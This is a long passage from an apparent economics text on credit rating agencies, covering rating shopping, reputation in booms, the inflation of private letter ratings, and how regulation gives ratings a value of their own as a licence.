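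This secrecy also hurts issuers. An issuer can't prove to investors that it hasn't shopped for ratings, so it buys more ratings than it needs. Sangiorgi and Spatt show that the agencies profit from these extra sales, which gives them a reason to keep their contacts with issuers private. In 2009 the SEC proposed making issuers disclose preliminary ratings, but it did not adopt the rule.

### Why two agencies can be worse than one

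Investors should learn more from two ratings than from one. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, half of investments are good. If each agency's signal is right 90 per cent of the time, an investment with one honest good rating has a 10 per cent chance of being bad. If a second honest agency independently agrees, that chance falls to 1.2 per cent.

But the two agencies will disagree on 18 per cent of investments, and the issuer will then publish only the good rating. Trusting investors believe it and buy two units, when the evidence justifies only one. Sophisticated investors work out that the other rating was bad. They find the price too high and buy nothing, although they would have bought one unit at a fair price. With a single honest agency, the issuer would have no good rating to publish whenever that agency's signal was bad.

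Bolton and colleagues compare the total gain to investors, issuers and agencies, using the true risks rather than what trusting investors believe. They find that this total is always higher with one honest agency than with two honest agencies whose ratings the issuer can choose between. The result depends on there being many trusting investors, and the model's assumptions imply that they make up more than half of the market. If all investors were sophisticated, the issuer would gain nothing by hiding a rating. The result also depends on the issuer's freedom to choose. If the issuer had to buy and publish both ratings, investors would benefit from the second opinion.

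Competition could still help if it made agencies more honest. It lowers both the extra fee an agency can earn by lying and the future profit it puts at risk. A second good rating raises the price less than the first, so an issuer will pay less for it. But an agency that shares the market also has less future business to protect. Bolton and colleagues show that two agencies can be honest where a single one would lie, and that investors are then better off with two. This result requires that relatively few investors are trusting and that the second rating adds little information.

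In a two-period version, where future profit comes from selling the same kind of rating, the two effects cancel exactly. The fee appears on both sides of the condition for honesty, as in Lo's version of the model by Mathis and colleagues, so two agencies are no more honest than one. The issuer can still shop between them, and the single agency always does better.

### One rating or two?

If issuers shop for ratings and agencies keep to their standards, a security with one rating should be riskier than a similar security with two, because a second agency may have refused to give the grade the issuer wanted. Researchers have tested this on structured securities and reached opposite conclusions.

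Benmelech and Dlugosz studied 30,499 tranches that CDOs had bought as assets. After allowing for the year of issue and the type of security, they found that tranches with one rating were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than the others, which is consistent with shopping. For AAA tranches the difference was about 14 points. The raw figures show the opposite pattern. By January 2008, agencies had downgraded 12.8 per cent of the tranches with one rating, 16.2 per cent of those with two and 21.8 per cent of those with three. But the tranches with one rating tended to be older. Only 26 per cent of them dated from 2006 or 2007, when lending standards were at their worst, compared with 55 per cent of those with two ratings.

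Benmelech and Dlugosz also describe a case that looks very much like shopping. When S&P rated CDOs built from corporate debt, including those built from company loans (collateralized loan obligations, or CLOs), it assumed that companies in different industries default independently. In December 2005 S&P updated its CDO criteria and put 35 tranches from 18 deals on watch. Fourteen of the 18 deals had a rating from S&P alone, as we would expect if bankers had taken them to the agency with the most lenient model. But they doubt that shopping caused the collapse in ratings, since more than 80 per cent of the tranches in their sample had ratings from two or three agencies.

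Griffin and colleagues looked at AAA tranches from 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P did worse than those rated by only one of them, the opposite of what the researchers expected if shopping were the only problem. The odds of an "event of default" were about a third as high for CDOs rated by just one of the two. Such an event occurs when a CDO breaks a condition in its prospectus, for example by missing an interest payment, so the result doesn't depend on the agencies' later opinions. However, the CDOs with one rating were only 11 per cent of the sample, and the gap came mainly from deals issued in 2006 and 2007.

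The two results are compatible because they concern different securities. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, 97 per cent of the tranches with one rating were backed by home loans and only 35 came from CDOs. Griffin and colleagues studied CDOs. They also followed ratings until June 2010, while Benmelech and Dlugosz's data stop before most of the downgrades. Investors therefore had reason to be wary of a mortgage security with a single rating, but no reason to trust a CDO more because it had two AAA ratings.

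### How the second agency came to agree

Moody's and S&P disagreed widely about the risk of CDOs but almost always gave them the same top grade. Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96 per cent by value got AAA from both. The agencies did not discuss their ratings with each other, but the banker could tell one what the other had proposed.

Griffin and colleagues estimated the largest AAA share that each agency's model allowed in the 716 CDOs. When S&P's model allowed 10 percentage points less than Moody's, S&P added about 7 points to its own result, and Moody's added about 3.5 points when its model was stricter by the same amount. An independent agency should not need a rival's model to judge a CDO's assets, so these adjustments look like catering to issuers.

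The later downgrades support the same conclusion. Larger adjustments were followed by worse downgrades at both agencies, as Griffin and Tang had earlier found at one. Where S&P had originally judged the assets to be riskier than Moody's did, it later downgraded the CDO more severely than Moody's did. S&P moved back towards its first opinion once the crisis forced it to act and the issuer's fee was no longer at stake.

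Part of the pattern could have a more innocent cause. Bankers seem to have designed many deals around Moody's model, since the final AAA shares were on average 6.5 points from what that model allowed and 8.4 points from what S&P's allowed. S&P's adjustments would then follow Moody's model even if S&P ignored its rival. But S&P would still have been approving AAA tranches that its own model did not support. Catering explains why a second rating was worth so little, but not why CDOs with two ratings did worse. Griffin and colleagues suggest that bankers may have sought two ratings for their weaker deals, or sold those deals to less sophisticated investors.

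An agency got little recognition for refusing to cater to issuers. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the group at Moody's that rated CDOs of asset-backed securities, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Investors saw those ratings but not the refusal, so Moody's lost a fee without gaining any reputation for strictness. An agency could lose far more business by raising its standards across a whole market. Sangiorgi and Spatt cite a 2007 report that Moody's share of commercial mortgage deals fell from 75 to 25 per cent after it became stricter.

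### New competitors

For most of the late twentieth century, Moody's and S&P dominated the market for corporate bond ratings. Fitch's growth into a serious third competitor let economists test whether competition improves ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that ratings from Moody's and S&P got worse as Fitch grew. The two agencies' ratings rose, matched bond yields less closely and became less useful for predicting default.

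According to Griffin and colleagues, Becker and Milbourn found no sign that shopping was responsible, so the older agencies had apparently relaxed their own standards. This fits Klein and Leffler's argument that a seller protects its reputation only if future business is profitable enough, because a third agency reduces the profit the other two can expect from staying honest.

However, Fitch may have won more business in industries where ratings were rising, or becoming less accurate, for other reasons. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, repeated the test with controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings. The evidence that competition damaged corporate ratings is therefore much weaker than the evidence that agencies catered to CDO issuers, where Griffin and colleagues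 could compare the two agencies' assumptions about the same deal.

The effect of a new agency probably also depends on whether it competes for investors' or issuers' business. An agency that wants investors' business, as Egan-Jones did, has a reason to expose a rival's generous rating, while one that wants issuers' business, as Fitch did, has a reason to match it.

Issuers of mortgage securities have had more agencies to choose from since the crisis. Smaller firms such as DBRS and Kroll have taken a substantial share of the residential market from the three large ones. In commercial mortgage securities, a procedural mistake in 2011 shut S&P out of a large part of the market for more than a year. S&P then began to rate securities higher than other agencies rated the same ones, which it had not done before, particularly in large deals and deals from important issuers. An agency with a damaged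 reputation can evidently try to recover business by pleasing issuers, which may be quicker than regaining investors' trust.

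## Does reputation weaken in booms?

An agency that protects its reputation gives up more income in a boom, and investors are less likely to discover its mistakes because few borrowers default. *Ratings quality over the business cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2013) models these incentives and concludes that ratings should be less accurate in booms than in downturns. Studies of mortgage and corporate ratings have found this pattern. Yet most studies that cover several decades of US corporate ratings find that agencies have become stricter.

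### An agency that buys accuracy

In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's 2010 working paper, the agency always reports truthfully but decides how much to spend on finding out the truth, so the model covers an agency that skimps on staff. In each period an issuer brings a new investment, which is good with probability μ. As in Bolton and colleagues' model, only bad investments default, with probability *p*. The agency pays an analyst a wage *w*. Analysts always recognise a good investment but catch a bad one only with probability *z*, which rises with the wage. The agency earns a fee *f* for a good rating and nothing for a bad one. If an investment with a good rating defaults, investors never trust the agency again and it loses all its business.

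Let *V* be the value of the agency while it still has its reputation. Then

*V* = *f*(μ + (1 − μ)(1 − *z*)) − *w* + δ(1 − (1 − μ)(1 − *z*)*p*)*V*.

The first term is the expected fee, which the agency earns if the investment is good or if the analyst fails to detect that it is bad. The second is the wage. The third is the value of business from the next period on, which the agency keeps unless a bad investment goes undetected and then defaults.

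The agency raises the wage until another dollar of pay brings in only a dollar. This gives the first-order condition

(1 − μ)*z*′(*w*)(δ*pV* − *f*) = 1,

where *z*′(*w*) is the increase in the chance of catching a bad investment that one more dollar buys. Catching a bad investment saves the agency δ*pV*, the expected cost of exposure, but it also costs the agency the fee. If the fee is larger than δ*pV*, the agency would rather not know that an investment is bad and has no reason to pay for skill.

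### Why a temporary rise in fees does the damage

When the fee is higher, an agency loses more by turning down a bad investment today. If the fee stays high, the agency's future business is also worth more. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro therefore call the effect of a permanently higher fee on ratings quality ambiguous. The effect has the same sign as δ(1 + *p*μ) − 1, which is negative only if the agency is too impatient to pay for any skill. For an agency that does pay for skill, a permanent rise should improve its ratings, which is consistent with Klein and Leffler's argument about profitable sellers.

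A variation on one of the working paper's examples shows how a permanent rise in the fee differs from a temporary one. Suppose half of all investments are good, half of the bad ones default, δ is 0.95, and the chance of catching a bad investment is the square root of the analyst's wage. With a constant fee of 1.5, the agency hires an analyst who catches 28 per cent of bad investments. If the fee rises permanently to 2, the figure goes up to 39 per cent. If the fee rises to 2 for only one period, the agency's future profits are worth no more than before, and the figure drops to 15 per cent.

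In the main version of the model, conditions in each period are independent of those in the last, so every boom is temporary. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9 and the agency's future business is worth 20. In a boom, the agency earns a fee of 3 for giving a bad investment a good rating, and the investment has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting and exposing the agency. The expected cost to the agency is 0.9 × 20 × 0.05, or 0.9. In a slump, the fee is 1 and the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, so the expected cost is 3.6.

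Default risk matters more than the fee in this example. If the chance of exposure stayed at 20 per cent, even the boom fee of 3 would not cover the expected cost of 3.6. If it were 5 per cent in a slump, even a fee of 1 would cover the expected cost of 0.9. The example is extreme, because investors who knew the agency had stopped looking for bad investments would ignore its ratings. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro consider milder cases, in which the agency spends less on skill in a boom but still enough to keep investors buying.

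Two other features of a boom reduce that spending. There are fewer bad investments for a skilled analyst to catch, and good analysts cost more because banks want to hire them. The working paper quotes a *New York Times* report that companies like Goldman Sachs offered million-dollar pay packages to agency analysts at the height of the mortgage boom, and that four people left one unit at Fitch for financial companies around the same time. In October 2006, an S&P employee complained in an e-mail of a "severe understaffing situation" that did not show up in the firm's revenue.

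### Booms that people expect to last

The agency has more reason to be careful in a boom if the boom is likely to continue. Suppose next year's business is worth 30 if there is a boom and 10 if there is a slump. With an even chance of each, the average is 20, as before. If current conditions have a four-in-five chance of continuing, the average rises to 26 in a boom, and the expected cost of passing a bad investment rises from 0.9 to 1.17. In a slump the average falls to 14, and the cost falls from 3.6 to 2.52. The agency is still more careful in the slump, but the gap is smaller than with even odds. If conditions instead have a four-in-five chance of reversing, the costs are 0.63 in the boom and 4.68 in the slump, and the gap is larger.

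The agencies' incentive to protect their reputations before 2008 may therefore have depended on what they expected to happen. Fitch's staff told an investor in 2007 that their model assumed house prices would keep rising. If managers believed that, they had valuable future business to protect but little fear that a default would expose them. Managers who privately thought the market was near its end had less reason to protect their reputation.

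Bar-Isaac and Shapiro found much the same pattern with two competing agencies, though the effect of analysts' pay became ambiguous. An agency does careful work partly because its rival may fail and leave it with the whole market. If it expects its rival to do good work, it therefore spends less on its own. In their numerical example, each of two competitors earns half of a monopolist's fee. When the agencies are more patient (δ = 0.95), a monopolist catches 68 per cent of bad investments and each competitor catches 58 per cent. When they are less patient (δ = 0.9), the monopolist catches 33 per cent and each competitor catches 38 per cent.

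### Mortgage ratings before the crash

To test whether standards fell in the housing boom, researchers need to know how risky the loans looked at the time. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, matched 3,144 mortgage deals from 2001 to 2007 with the records of 12.1 million loans. The deals were either subprime or "Alt-A", whose borrowers had better credit records, though many gave little proof of their income.

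They built a simple model to predict how many loans in each deal would be seriously overdue within a year. To avoid hindsight, they re-estimated it for each half-year of deals using only earlier data. They then looked at the share of each deal that was not rated AAA, the cushion that protects AAA investors from losses, which should have been larger for riskier loans. They also allowed for bond insurance, the spare interest that could absorb losses, and the concentration of loans in a few states.

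For loans of the same predicted risk, the cushion grew between 2001 and the end of 2004. Between early 2005 and mid-2007, it shrank by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 points for Alt-A deals. These declines were large relative to the average cushion over the whole period, which was 17.6 per cent for subprime and 6.9 per cent for Alt-A. The agencies had kept the AAA share of subprime deals roughly constant while the loans became much riskier. The decline coincided with the peak in business, when banks issued about 250 new deals a quarter.

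Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's theory can explain this decline, but Ashcraft and colleagues considered two other explanations. Agencies say they try to look past short-term changes in the economy, so they may have deliberately ignored the slowdown in house prices. But that slowdown accounts for only about half of the decline. The agencies may also have learned slowly. Loans from 2003 to 2005 had few early defaults, which could have reassured them for too long. Frank Raiter, a former head of mortgage ratings at S&P, later said that in 2004 and 2005 the firm repeatedly postponed a new model with more recent default data, and never fully adopted it.

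Slow learning could also explain why the agencies became stricter before 2005, since loans from 2001 and 2002 had more early defaults. Incentive theories explain this less easily. An agency might build its reputation when it expects a profitable boom, and Bar-Isaac and Shapiro predict better ratings when forecasts are good. But it is easy to fit that explanation to the dates once we know when the boom came, so testing it would require evidence of what the agencies expected in 2003.

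The extra interest that He and colleagues found on large issuers' tranches appeared only in the boom years, and other evidence also points to that period. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro report that, in Griffin and Tang's CDO data, the agency's upward adjustments grew from 6 per cent of a deal in 2003 to 18.2 per cent in 2007.

Ashcraft and colleagues found that mortgage deals with many loans to borrowers who gave little or no proof of income did worse than their ratings implied, even compared with other risky deals. This was true of deals from every year from 2001 to 2007, so slack standards in a boom can't be the whole reason, although for subprime deals the problem was greater at the peak. An agency had little way to check what these borrowers said they earned, and investors had even less.

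### Corporate ratings in booms

Mortgage securities were fairly new, so their ratings might have been wrong even without the boom. Dilly and Mählmann (2016), in *Is There a "Boom Bias" in Agency Ratings?*, therefore looked at ordinary corporate bonds. An earlier version in Dilly (2014), *Three Essays on Rating Quality*, covered almost 10,000 US bonds issued between 1990 and 2007.

In booms, the agencies' first ratings of new bonds were higher than the interest rates investors demanded would imply, and higher than benchmark ratings free of the issuer-pays conflict. The agencies also later downgraded bonds from boom years more heavily than other bonds. The downgrades are the weakest evidence that ratings were inflated, because even an honest rating from just before a recession is likely to fall. The comparison with benchmark ratings is better evidence, since both raters faced the same economy,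 but it would overstate how inflated the ratings were if the benchmark agency is unusually pessimistic in booms. Dilly and Mählmann also checked whether competition, changes in companies' finances or gradual changes in standards could explain the results, and concluded that they could not.

Two further studies support the pattern. *The Rules of the Rating Game* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2018) found that changes in corporate ratings gave investors little information when the economy was booming and regulation favoured highly rated bonds. *The stability and accuracy of credit ratings* (Viegas de Carvalho, Laux and Pereira, 2014) examined Moody's and S&P's ratings of US non-financial companies from 1994 to 2011 and found some evidence that they sorted companies by risk best towards the end of recessions. In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, an agency would have good reason to build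 its reputation at that point, because business is poor but likely to improve.

However, Viegas de Carvalho and colleagues also found that ratings were no more accurate in periods when the agencies changed them more. These changes peaked shortly before companies issued a lot of new bonds. An agency that appears vigilant then can attract new clients, whether or not its ratings have improved.

### Have the agencies become stricter?

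Most researchers who looked at longer periods have found that rating standards for US companies tightened. Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo worked out how S&P rated companies from 1985 to 1996 and applied the same standards to companies from 1997 to 2009. According to London Business School's *Have credit rating agencies become too lenient*, the actual ratings were lower than the old standards implied, even though default rates had declined. Standards tightened by about three notches between 1985 and 2009. In *Rating Standards around the World*, Attig, Driss and El Ghoul found that standards tightened by about 1.5 notches for US companies between 2000 and 2016, and by 2.2 notches in other developed countries. In emerging countries, standards loosened by about 1.1 notches after 2005.

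The trend toward tighter standards depends on how researchers define a company of the same quality. Krystyniak and Staneva (2024), in *The myth of tightening credit rating standards*, found that it came mostly from two measures, a company's market value and the volatility of its shares. A company worth $1 billion was larger relative to its peers in 1985 than in 2009, so an agency might reasonably give it a lower rating in 2009. When Krystyniak and Staneva compared each company with the average company of its time, they found little evidence of tightening. Their method fits S&P's description of its ratings as relative opinions.

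Even if the tightening was real, agencies could still have been too generous in booms. Three notches over 24 years is an eighth of a notch a year, so an agency tightening at that rate could be half a notch too generous during a boom and still look much stricter after two decades. Stricter ratings also aren't necessarily more accurate. Attig and colleagues found that as US standards tightened, ratings became less closely related to bond yields and to estimates of the chance of default.

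The period just before the crash is harder to reconcile with a simple theory that reputation weakens in booms. Alp (2013), in *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards*, studied corporate ratings from 1985 to 2007. Until 2002 the agencies became stricter with investment-grade companies and more lenient with speculative ones. After that they became stricter with both, while loosening their standards for mortgage securities. According to Attig and colleagues, Alp attributes the stricter corporate ratings after 2002 to criticism and regulatory pressure after the agencies failed to foresee the collapses of Enron and the telephone company WorldCom.

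A threat to an agency's reputation can evidently make it stricter even when the economy is growing. But any lesson the agencies learned from Enron did not prevent lax mortgage ratings after 2004. This contrast fits Hunt's and Elamin's view that an agency can protect its name in one market while neglecting it in another. It also suggests that a boom in a particular product matters more than the state of the economy.

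*Market Power and Credit Rating Standards* (Hung, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) offers another explanation for the long trend. In 27 developed markets between 1994 and 2016, ratings became stricter after the agencies' market share grew. They became less strict after US authorities officially recognised a local competitor. Hung and colleagues conclude that agencies with more market power have more reason to protect their reputations, the effect we would expect from a lasting rise in profits.

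### Ratings that few people see

Private credit is lending outside banks and public markets, often by investment funds. Its rapid growth in the 2020s has created a new boom in ratings. Many of these loans have a "private letter rating", which usually only the issuer and selected investors can see. US life insurers are among the largest buyers. In June 2026, The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* put the insurers' privately rated assets at about $481 billion, or 12 per cent of their rated credit investments, at the end of 2025, up from less than 2 per cent in 2018.

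Smaller agencies have won most of this new work. Moody's, S&P and Fitch together rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialised agencies rose from about 2,000 to 7,000, according to International Monetary Fund figures that Institutional Investor reported. The Bank for International Settlements warned in October 2025 that smaller agencies may face commercial pressure to give favourable grades, as *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (2025) reported. This warning does not measure how far any rating was wrong.

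In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, every investor sees the rating and the default and then abandons the agency. Secrecy removes much of that punishment. In the slump described earlier, a bad investment had a 20 per cent chance of defaulting. If only a quarter of such defaults became known to the investors who decide the agency's future, the chance of exposure would be 5 per cent. The expected cost of passing a bad investment would then fall from 3.6 to 0.9, less than the fee of 1. A private rating can therefore give an agency the same incentives in a slump as in a boom.

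Public trading can expose a bad rating before any default. Using a model, Piccolo and Shapiro (2022) show in *Credit Ratings and Market Information* that agencies have more reason to be accurate when market prices reveal their errors. Dilly and Mählmann found support for this in more than 4,000 corporate bond issues. They looked at credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default and whose prices give a public estimate of the risk. When investors actively traded swaps on a company, its ratings changed sooner and predicted default better. The swaps may not have caused the whole difference, since companies with active swaps may also be easier to rate.

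Buyers of private loans can usually study them closely. Industry representatives told Alternative Credit Investor that insurers decide for themselves whether a rating is valid and that many make their own assessments. But insurers, like the banks that held AAA tranches, need less capital when the rating is high. The Royal Gazette reports that an insurer must set aside about $1.5 million in capital for a $100 million bond rated BBB, less than half of what it would need if the bond were rated BB+.

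Lenders' interest in high grades may also have affected the ratings of Indian bank loans. Gopalan, Gopalan and Koharki (2018) found in *How Good are Bank Loan Ratings in India* that the ratings were too high for borrowers that outsiders knew less about.

### How inflated are private ratings?

US state insurance regulators set common standards through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose analysts grade some of the securities that insurers hold. The NAIC compared its own grades for 109 securities with the private ratings that replaced them in 2023. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reports that about 97 per cent got a better grade from the private agency, and that the average improvement was 2.74 notches. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* gives averages of 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones.

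These figures probably exaggerate the general difference. An insurer has most reason to seek a private rating when it thinks the NAIC's grade is too harsh, so securities with unusually harsh grades were more likely to switch to private ratings. The sample was also small compared with the 8,152 privately rated securities that insurers held, according to KBRA, one of the main private rating agencies. After the industry objected, the NAIC withdrew the study for further editing, and by June 2026 it had not published a new version.

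Actual losses are better evidence than a disagreement between two raters. In 2026 Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School compared private and public ratings across more than $4 trillion of insurers' assets. Privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade. A private BBB was about as risky as a public BB+ or BB. According to Institutional Investor, agencies also downgraded the privately rated bonds less often, although more of them went bad. Later downgrades therefore did not make up for generous first ratings.

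The losses were still below 1 per cent, and the study covers fairly good years. It also does not show which agencies rated the assets that lost money, so the problem may lie with only a few of them. KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, another major provider, replied that they apply the same standards to public and private ratings, and Morningstar called the conclusions "severely flawed". Li, Oh and Ricciardi estimated that accurate ratings would require insurers to hold another $4.5 billion in capital, about 0.9 per cent of their privately rated assets. The measured inflation of ratings alone would therefore not threaten the industry, though a severe recession could reveal larger errors.

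*Market Knows Best* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, also found extra risk worth about three notches in bonds with private ratings, but it attributes a substantial part of this to the difficulty of selling the bonds rather than to a hidden risk of default. Investors want more interest on a bond they can't easily sell, even if it is perfectly safe. This explanation matters less for the Columbia result, which rests on credit losses. The Chicago paper also found that insurers turned to private ratings in much greater numbers after regulators proposed a change in capital charges, especially the insurers most affected by the change. The boom in private ratings therefore came partly from buyers who wanted to hold less capital.

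Private credit is not a clean test of whether booms weaken reputation, because business grew while ratings were secret and buyers gained from high grades. A downturn would help to separate these causes. Private ratings should become more accurate as defaults rise and business slows if the boom is mainly to blame, but stay inflated if secrecy is. Defaults have begun to provide this test. The car lender Tricolor and the car-parts maker First Brands collapsed in 2025, and default rates in private credit had reached record highs by June 2026, according to Rosanes in *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*.

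Regulators acted before the result was known. By the summer of 2026 the NAIC had the power to challenge individual ratings that insurers use to set their capital. Its staff can ask to set a rating aside only if their own grade differs by at least three notches, so a private rating that is two notches too high would stand.

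## Did the agencies lose business after their ratings failed?

Fear of losing business can keep an agency honest only if customers leave when its ratings fail. The three large agencies lost a lot of income after the mortgage securities they had rated AAA collapsed, but mostly because banks stopped creating such securities. They have since lost structured finance work to smaller rivals, but very little other work.

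### Fewer deals or less trust?

An agency's revenue depends on how much debt issuers sell, the agency's share of the work and its prices. A fall in revenue that comes from lower debt sales is not evidence that the agency lost trust. Moody's accounts are the easiest to follow, because S&P and Fitch belonged to larger groups. Its revenue fell from $2.26 billion in 2007 to $1.76 billion in 2008. Nearly all of the fall came from structured finance, where fees dropped by more than half because there was little left to rate. *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) reports that banks' commercial mortgage deals fell from about 200 a year in 2005–2007 to fewer than 50 in 2008.

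Moody's lost less business than its shareholders expected. Its shares fell 15 per cent in a day in May 2008, when it said it was investigating errors that might have given some securities an undeserved AAA. But companies kept hiring it. Its revenue from corporate ratings rose from $408 million in 2009 to $564 million in 2010, and by 2011 its total revenue was slightly above the 2007 figure. Profitability recovered more slowly, with operating profit still only 38 per cent of revenue in 2010, compared with 50 per cent in 2007. Ratings brought in about $3.8 billion in 2024, compared with $1.6 billion in 2006, an increase of about half after inflation.

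Market shares are a better test of trust because they don't depend on how much debt issuers sell. The three large agencies had 98.8 per cent of outstanding ratings from officially recognised US agencies in 2007 and 94.15 per cent at the end of 2023 (SEC 2025). However, more than three-quarters of these ratings are for government debt, which smaller agencies rarely rate. Excluding government debt, the three had about 79 per cent.

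S&P, Moody's and Fitch lost the most market share in asset-backed securities, the category that includes mortgage securities. Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012) put their share at 91 per cent. By the end of 2023 it was 67 per cent, and DBRS and KBRA had nearly all the rest. Part of this fall does not reflect lost business, because DBRS had recently moved many of its ratings into the category from government debt.

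In Europe the three large agencies' combined market share doesn't seem to have fallen. Keogh reported in the Financial Mirror that Moody's and S&P had just over 70 per cent of the EU market by revenue in 2012 and Fitch almost 18 per cent. The *CRA Market Share Report* (2024) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, gives S&P 47.81 per cent of 2023 revenue, Moody's 30.59 and Fitch 11.86, or about 90 per cent together. Britain left the EU between those years, so the two sets of figures cover different markets.

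The agencies therefore lost the most business in the market where their ratings had failed worst, as Hunt's argument about separate reputations would predict. But issuers choose the agency, and Baghai and Becker cite research by Flynn and Ghent, who found that the new agencies in structured finance gave higher ratings than the established ones. Some issuers may have switched to get higher ratings, a practice known as rating shopping, rather than more reliable ones.

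### Why Arthur Andersen did not survive

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, collapsed within a year of the Enron scandal. It had audited Enron, and its staff had destroyed Enron documents. Clients were already leaving when US prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice in March 2002. A jury convicted it in June, and it stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

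Customers have little reason to switch suppliers when all the main ones fail together. An issuer that had lost faith in Moody's in 2008 could turn to S&P or Fitch, but they had made much the same mistakes. By contrast, a company that was embarrassed to have Andersen as its auditor could hire one of four other large firms that had not audited Enron.

Andersen's clients also had a legal reason to leave. Under SEC rules, a convicted firm could not audit listed companies, so they would soon have needed another auditor whatever they thought of Andersen's work. The rating agencies, by contrast, kept their official approval. We can't tell how many clients would have stayed with Andersen if prosecutors had not charged it, so its collapse is weaker evidence for reputational discipline than it first appears.

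### When S&P was shut out

In 2011, a procedural mistake that didn't involve S&P's rivals shut S&P out of part of the commercial mortgage market. Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and credit ratings*, studied the consequences in "fusion" securities, which pool a few large commercial mortgages with many smaller ones. These made up about a third of the market for commercial mortgage securities.

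In December 2010, S&P changed how it calculated whether a property's income would cover its loan payments. The new method tended to require less protection for investors, but S&P's reports on new deals still gave figures from the old one. In July 2011, after investors asked about the method, S&P discovered the inconsistency and withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal that was about to close. The deal stalled for weeks, which angered issuers and investors. S&P rated no new fusion deals for more than a year afterwards.

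S&P published new criteria in September 2012, and some investors called them lenient. Within weeks, JP Morgan hired S&P to rate a deal. JP Morgan also hired three other agencies for the same deal, which some investors saw as an attempt to calm worries about S&P.

The 2016 version of the study covers 153 fusion deals from 2008 to 2014 and compares S&P's ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave the same tranches. Before July 2011, S&P had never disagreed with them on a fusion tranche. Afterwards, its ratings were about 0.09 of a notch higher on average. Many senior tranches get AAA from every agency, so S&P could not rate them any higher than the others did. Without those tranches, the gap was 0.23 of a notch. Across all tranches, the gap was 0.14 of a notch for issuers with a large share of the market, but Baghai and Becker found no clear gap for small issuers.

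S&P regained some of the business. Compared with its rivals and its own earlier position, its market share was 70 percentage points lower while it was shut out and 43 points lower from the end of the shutout through 2014. In other commercial mortgage securities, neither its share nor its ratings changed significantly compared with its rivals', so customers evidently treated its trouble as a problem with one product.

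Baghai and Becker can't prove that leniency won the business back, since S&P may also have cut its fees. They also can't show that S&P's ratings were too high. No fusion deal from 2011 to 2014 had defaulted when they wrote, so Moody's and Fitch may have been too strict. But better analysis by S&P would not explain why it was more generous mainly to large issuers. The SEC later treated parts of S&P's conduct as fraudulent, and the settlement barred S&P from rating new fusion deals for a year from January 2015.

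This is the clearest case of customers punishing a large agency, and they did it quickly. But S&P lost the business for withdrawing ratings it could no longer defend, not for issuing inaccurate ones. An agency that had kept quiet and let the Goldman deal close might have lost nothing. Moody's also lost business in this market again for being strict. Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, reported in 2014 that Wall Street had begun dropping Moody's from commercial mortgage deals the year before, after it demanded more protection for investors. In the basic condition for honesty, lost business is the penalty for misreporting. If customers also leave an agency for admitting a problem or for being strict, the fear of losing business discourages it from doing either.

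### Selling a licence

Issuers may keep hiring an agency that investors distrust because they need its approval. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, Partnoy (1999) argued that ratings had become less informative since the mid-1970s, even as the agencies became richer and more important. He attributed this to a "regulatory license". Regulators had let a few private firms decide how legal rules applied, so an agency could sell ratings that told nobody anything new.

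Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, trace these rules back to 1931, when US bank regulators let banks carry bonds rated BBB or better at book value but made them mark weaker bonds to market prices. In 1975 the SEC created an official category of "nationally recognized" agencies, at first only Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and used their ratings to set brokers' capital requirements. From 1991 money market funds had to buy mainly securities with one of the top two grades from at least two recognised agencies. Issuers who wanted to sell to these funds therefore usually needed two ratings, so a second agency could sell its rating alongside the first's as well as compete with it.

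If four-fifths of the earlier adviser's $4.5 million of future business depends on official approval, the adviser can lose only $900,000 by destroying its credibility. It would then misreport for an extra $1 million even if it knew everyone would find out.

Partnoy's evidence that ratings had become uninformative is weaker than his account of the rules. He points out, for example, that most ratings stayed constant in October 1998 while the credit quality and liquidity of most bonds plummeted. But agencies try to ignore short-lived panics, and a bond that is hard to sell may still be safe. He wanted regulators to replace ratings with credit spreads, but spreads jump in a panic, so rules based on them could force funds to sell at the worst time.

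Opp, Opp and Harris (2013), in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, turned the licence into a formal model with rational investors. A simplified example shows the main idea. Suppose half of all securities are good. Buyers gain $10 million from a good one and lose $10 million on a bad one, and the agency can find out which is which for $2 million. A AAA grade also saves the buyer *b* million in capital costs, and the agency can collect the whole gain in fees. If it checks every security and gives AAA only to the good ones, it earns an average of

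0.5 × (10 + *b*) − 2 = 3 + 0.5*b*.

If the agency gives AAA to everything without checking, buyers expect to break even on the securities themselves and will pay only for the capital saving, so the agency earns *b*. It stops checking once *b* is greater than 6. Exposure would not hurt it, because buyers already know that its ratings are worthless as information and pay anyway. In the full model, a smaller regulatory advantage can make ratings either more or less informative, but a large enough one always leads to inflated ratings.

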